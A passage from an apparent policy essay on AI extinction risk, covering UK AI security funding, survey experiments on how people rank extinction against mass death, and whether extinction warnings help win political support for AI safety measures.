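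The British increase is part of a package of around £600 million. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that the largest part is for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. As in Shulman and Thornley's package, most of the money goes toward a danger that has already killed millions of people. The government justified the spending by arguing that Britain will get the economic benefits of AI only if businesses and public services can withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats.

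Both countries budget far less than a self-interested population should spend if AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and Jones's other assumptions hold. The governments may believe the risk is much lower, doubt that more money would help, or not have done the calculation.

### How the public ranks extinction

Most people do not share Parfit's view that the death of the last survivors is the worst part of a catastrophe, at least when they first consider it. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and British students. In their main experiment, participants ranked a world with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Those who gave the expected order then said whether the gap was greater between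 no catastrophe and 80 per cent or between 80 and 100 per cent.

Only 23 per cent of the British participants in the control group chose the second gap, which the researchers call finding extinction uniquely bad. Other groups saw altered versions of the question:

| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Control | 23% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% |
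| Prompt to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Survivors' future would be very long and very good | 77% |

Under the accounting identity from the first section, if survivors recover fully, the first gap is worth 80 per cent of the present population and the second is worth 20 per cent plus *F*, so someone should choose the second gap if *F* is above 0.6. By that measure, about three-quarters of the control group gave the future less weight than 60 per cent of the people now alive. In the earlier model, a 3 per cent discount rate also gave an *F* of about 0.6.

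The zebra and infertility versions suggest that people attend mainly to the individuals who die. When those deaths matter less to them or do not occur, more people notice that a species is ending. The prompt about long-term consequences also reminded participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe, so some may have changed their view of the facts rather than of the value of future people. The last version stipulated that the future would be good, which is even harder to know and which no finance ministry can assure voters of.

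*How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2023), a later set of six studies by Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, measured how highly people rank preventing extinction. The 2,541 participants, from the United States and China, considered it a global priority that deserved far more resources, but only one of several important issues. Arguments did little to change these rankings. The median American participant estimated a 5 per cent chance of extinction this century and thought the chance would have to be around 30 per cent before prevention became society's highest priority.

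The two results are compatible, because a sentence about the future can change which of two hypothetical disasters people think is worse without changing how much they want their government to spend. A ministry that wanted to count altruistic willingness to pay for humanity's survival therefore could not infer it from the 23, 50 or 77 per cent figures.

### Whether warnings of extinction win support

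Some campaigners against AI's immediate harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, fear that talk of extinction will distract the public from them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them much more.

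That is some evidence that warnings of extinction do not backfire. It is weaker evidence that they help to pass laws, since people can worry about a danger without supporting a particular measure. A better test would be to show two groups the same bill, justify it to one by the risk of extinction and to the other by the risk of mass death, and compare their support.

Public support for safety rules may also already be so high that mentioning extinction would add little. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Gallup did not mention extinction in the question. It did not mention a price either, so the result is weak evidence about whether the public would support spending 1 per cent of GDP.

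Politicians and company leaders have attracted more attention by warning of extinction. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, cited it in a speech announcing what is now the AI Security Institute. A week later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Warnings of extinction had helped bring governments to the meeting, but the declaration they agreed on refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and does not mention extinction.

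Warnings of extinction also have a particular advantage in international negotiations, because no country could expect to survive. A government that expected an AI disaster to kill 60 per cent of its rivals' people but only 5 per cent of its own might still prefer to race ahead. However, these warnings work only on governments that believe them, and a catastrophe that threatened every country equally would give those governments almost the same reason to cooperate.

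The main political argument against relying on extinction is that many people will not believe it. An official might think there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill at least 5 billion people, but only a 0.05 per cent chance that it will kill all 8 billion. Those estimates imply more than 51 million expected deaths, of which extinction accounts for 4 million. An advocate who talks only about extinction therefore leaves out more than nine-tenths of the expected deaths implied by the official's own estimates.

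The argument from mass death will not persuade every sceptic. Someone who thinks AI systems will remain harmless tools has no more reason to expect 5 billion deaths than 8 billion. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' studies did not consider extinction far-fetched in the first place. The argument is most persuasive to people who doubt only that AI would find and kill the last survivors. Everyone else can more easily imagine an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid, and SB 53 and the EU code already name dangers of these kinds.
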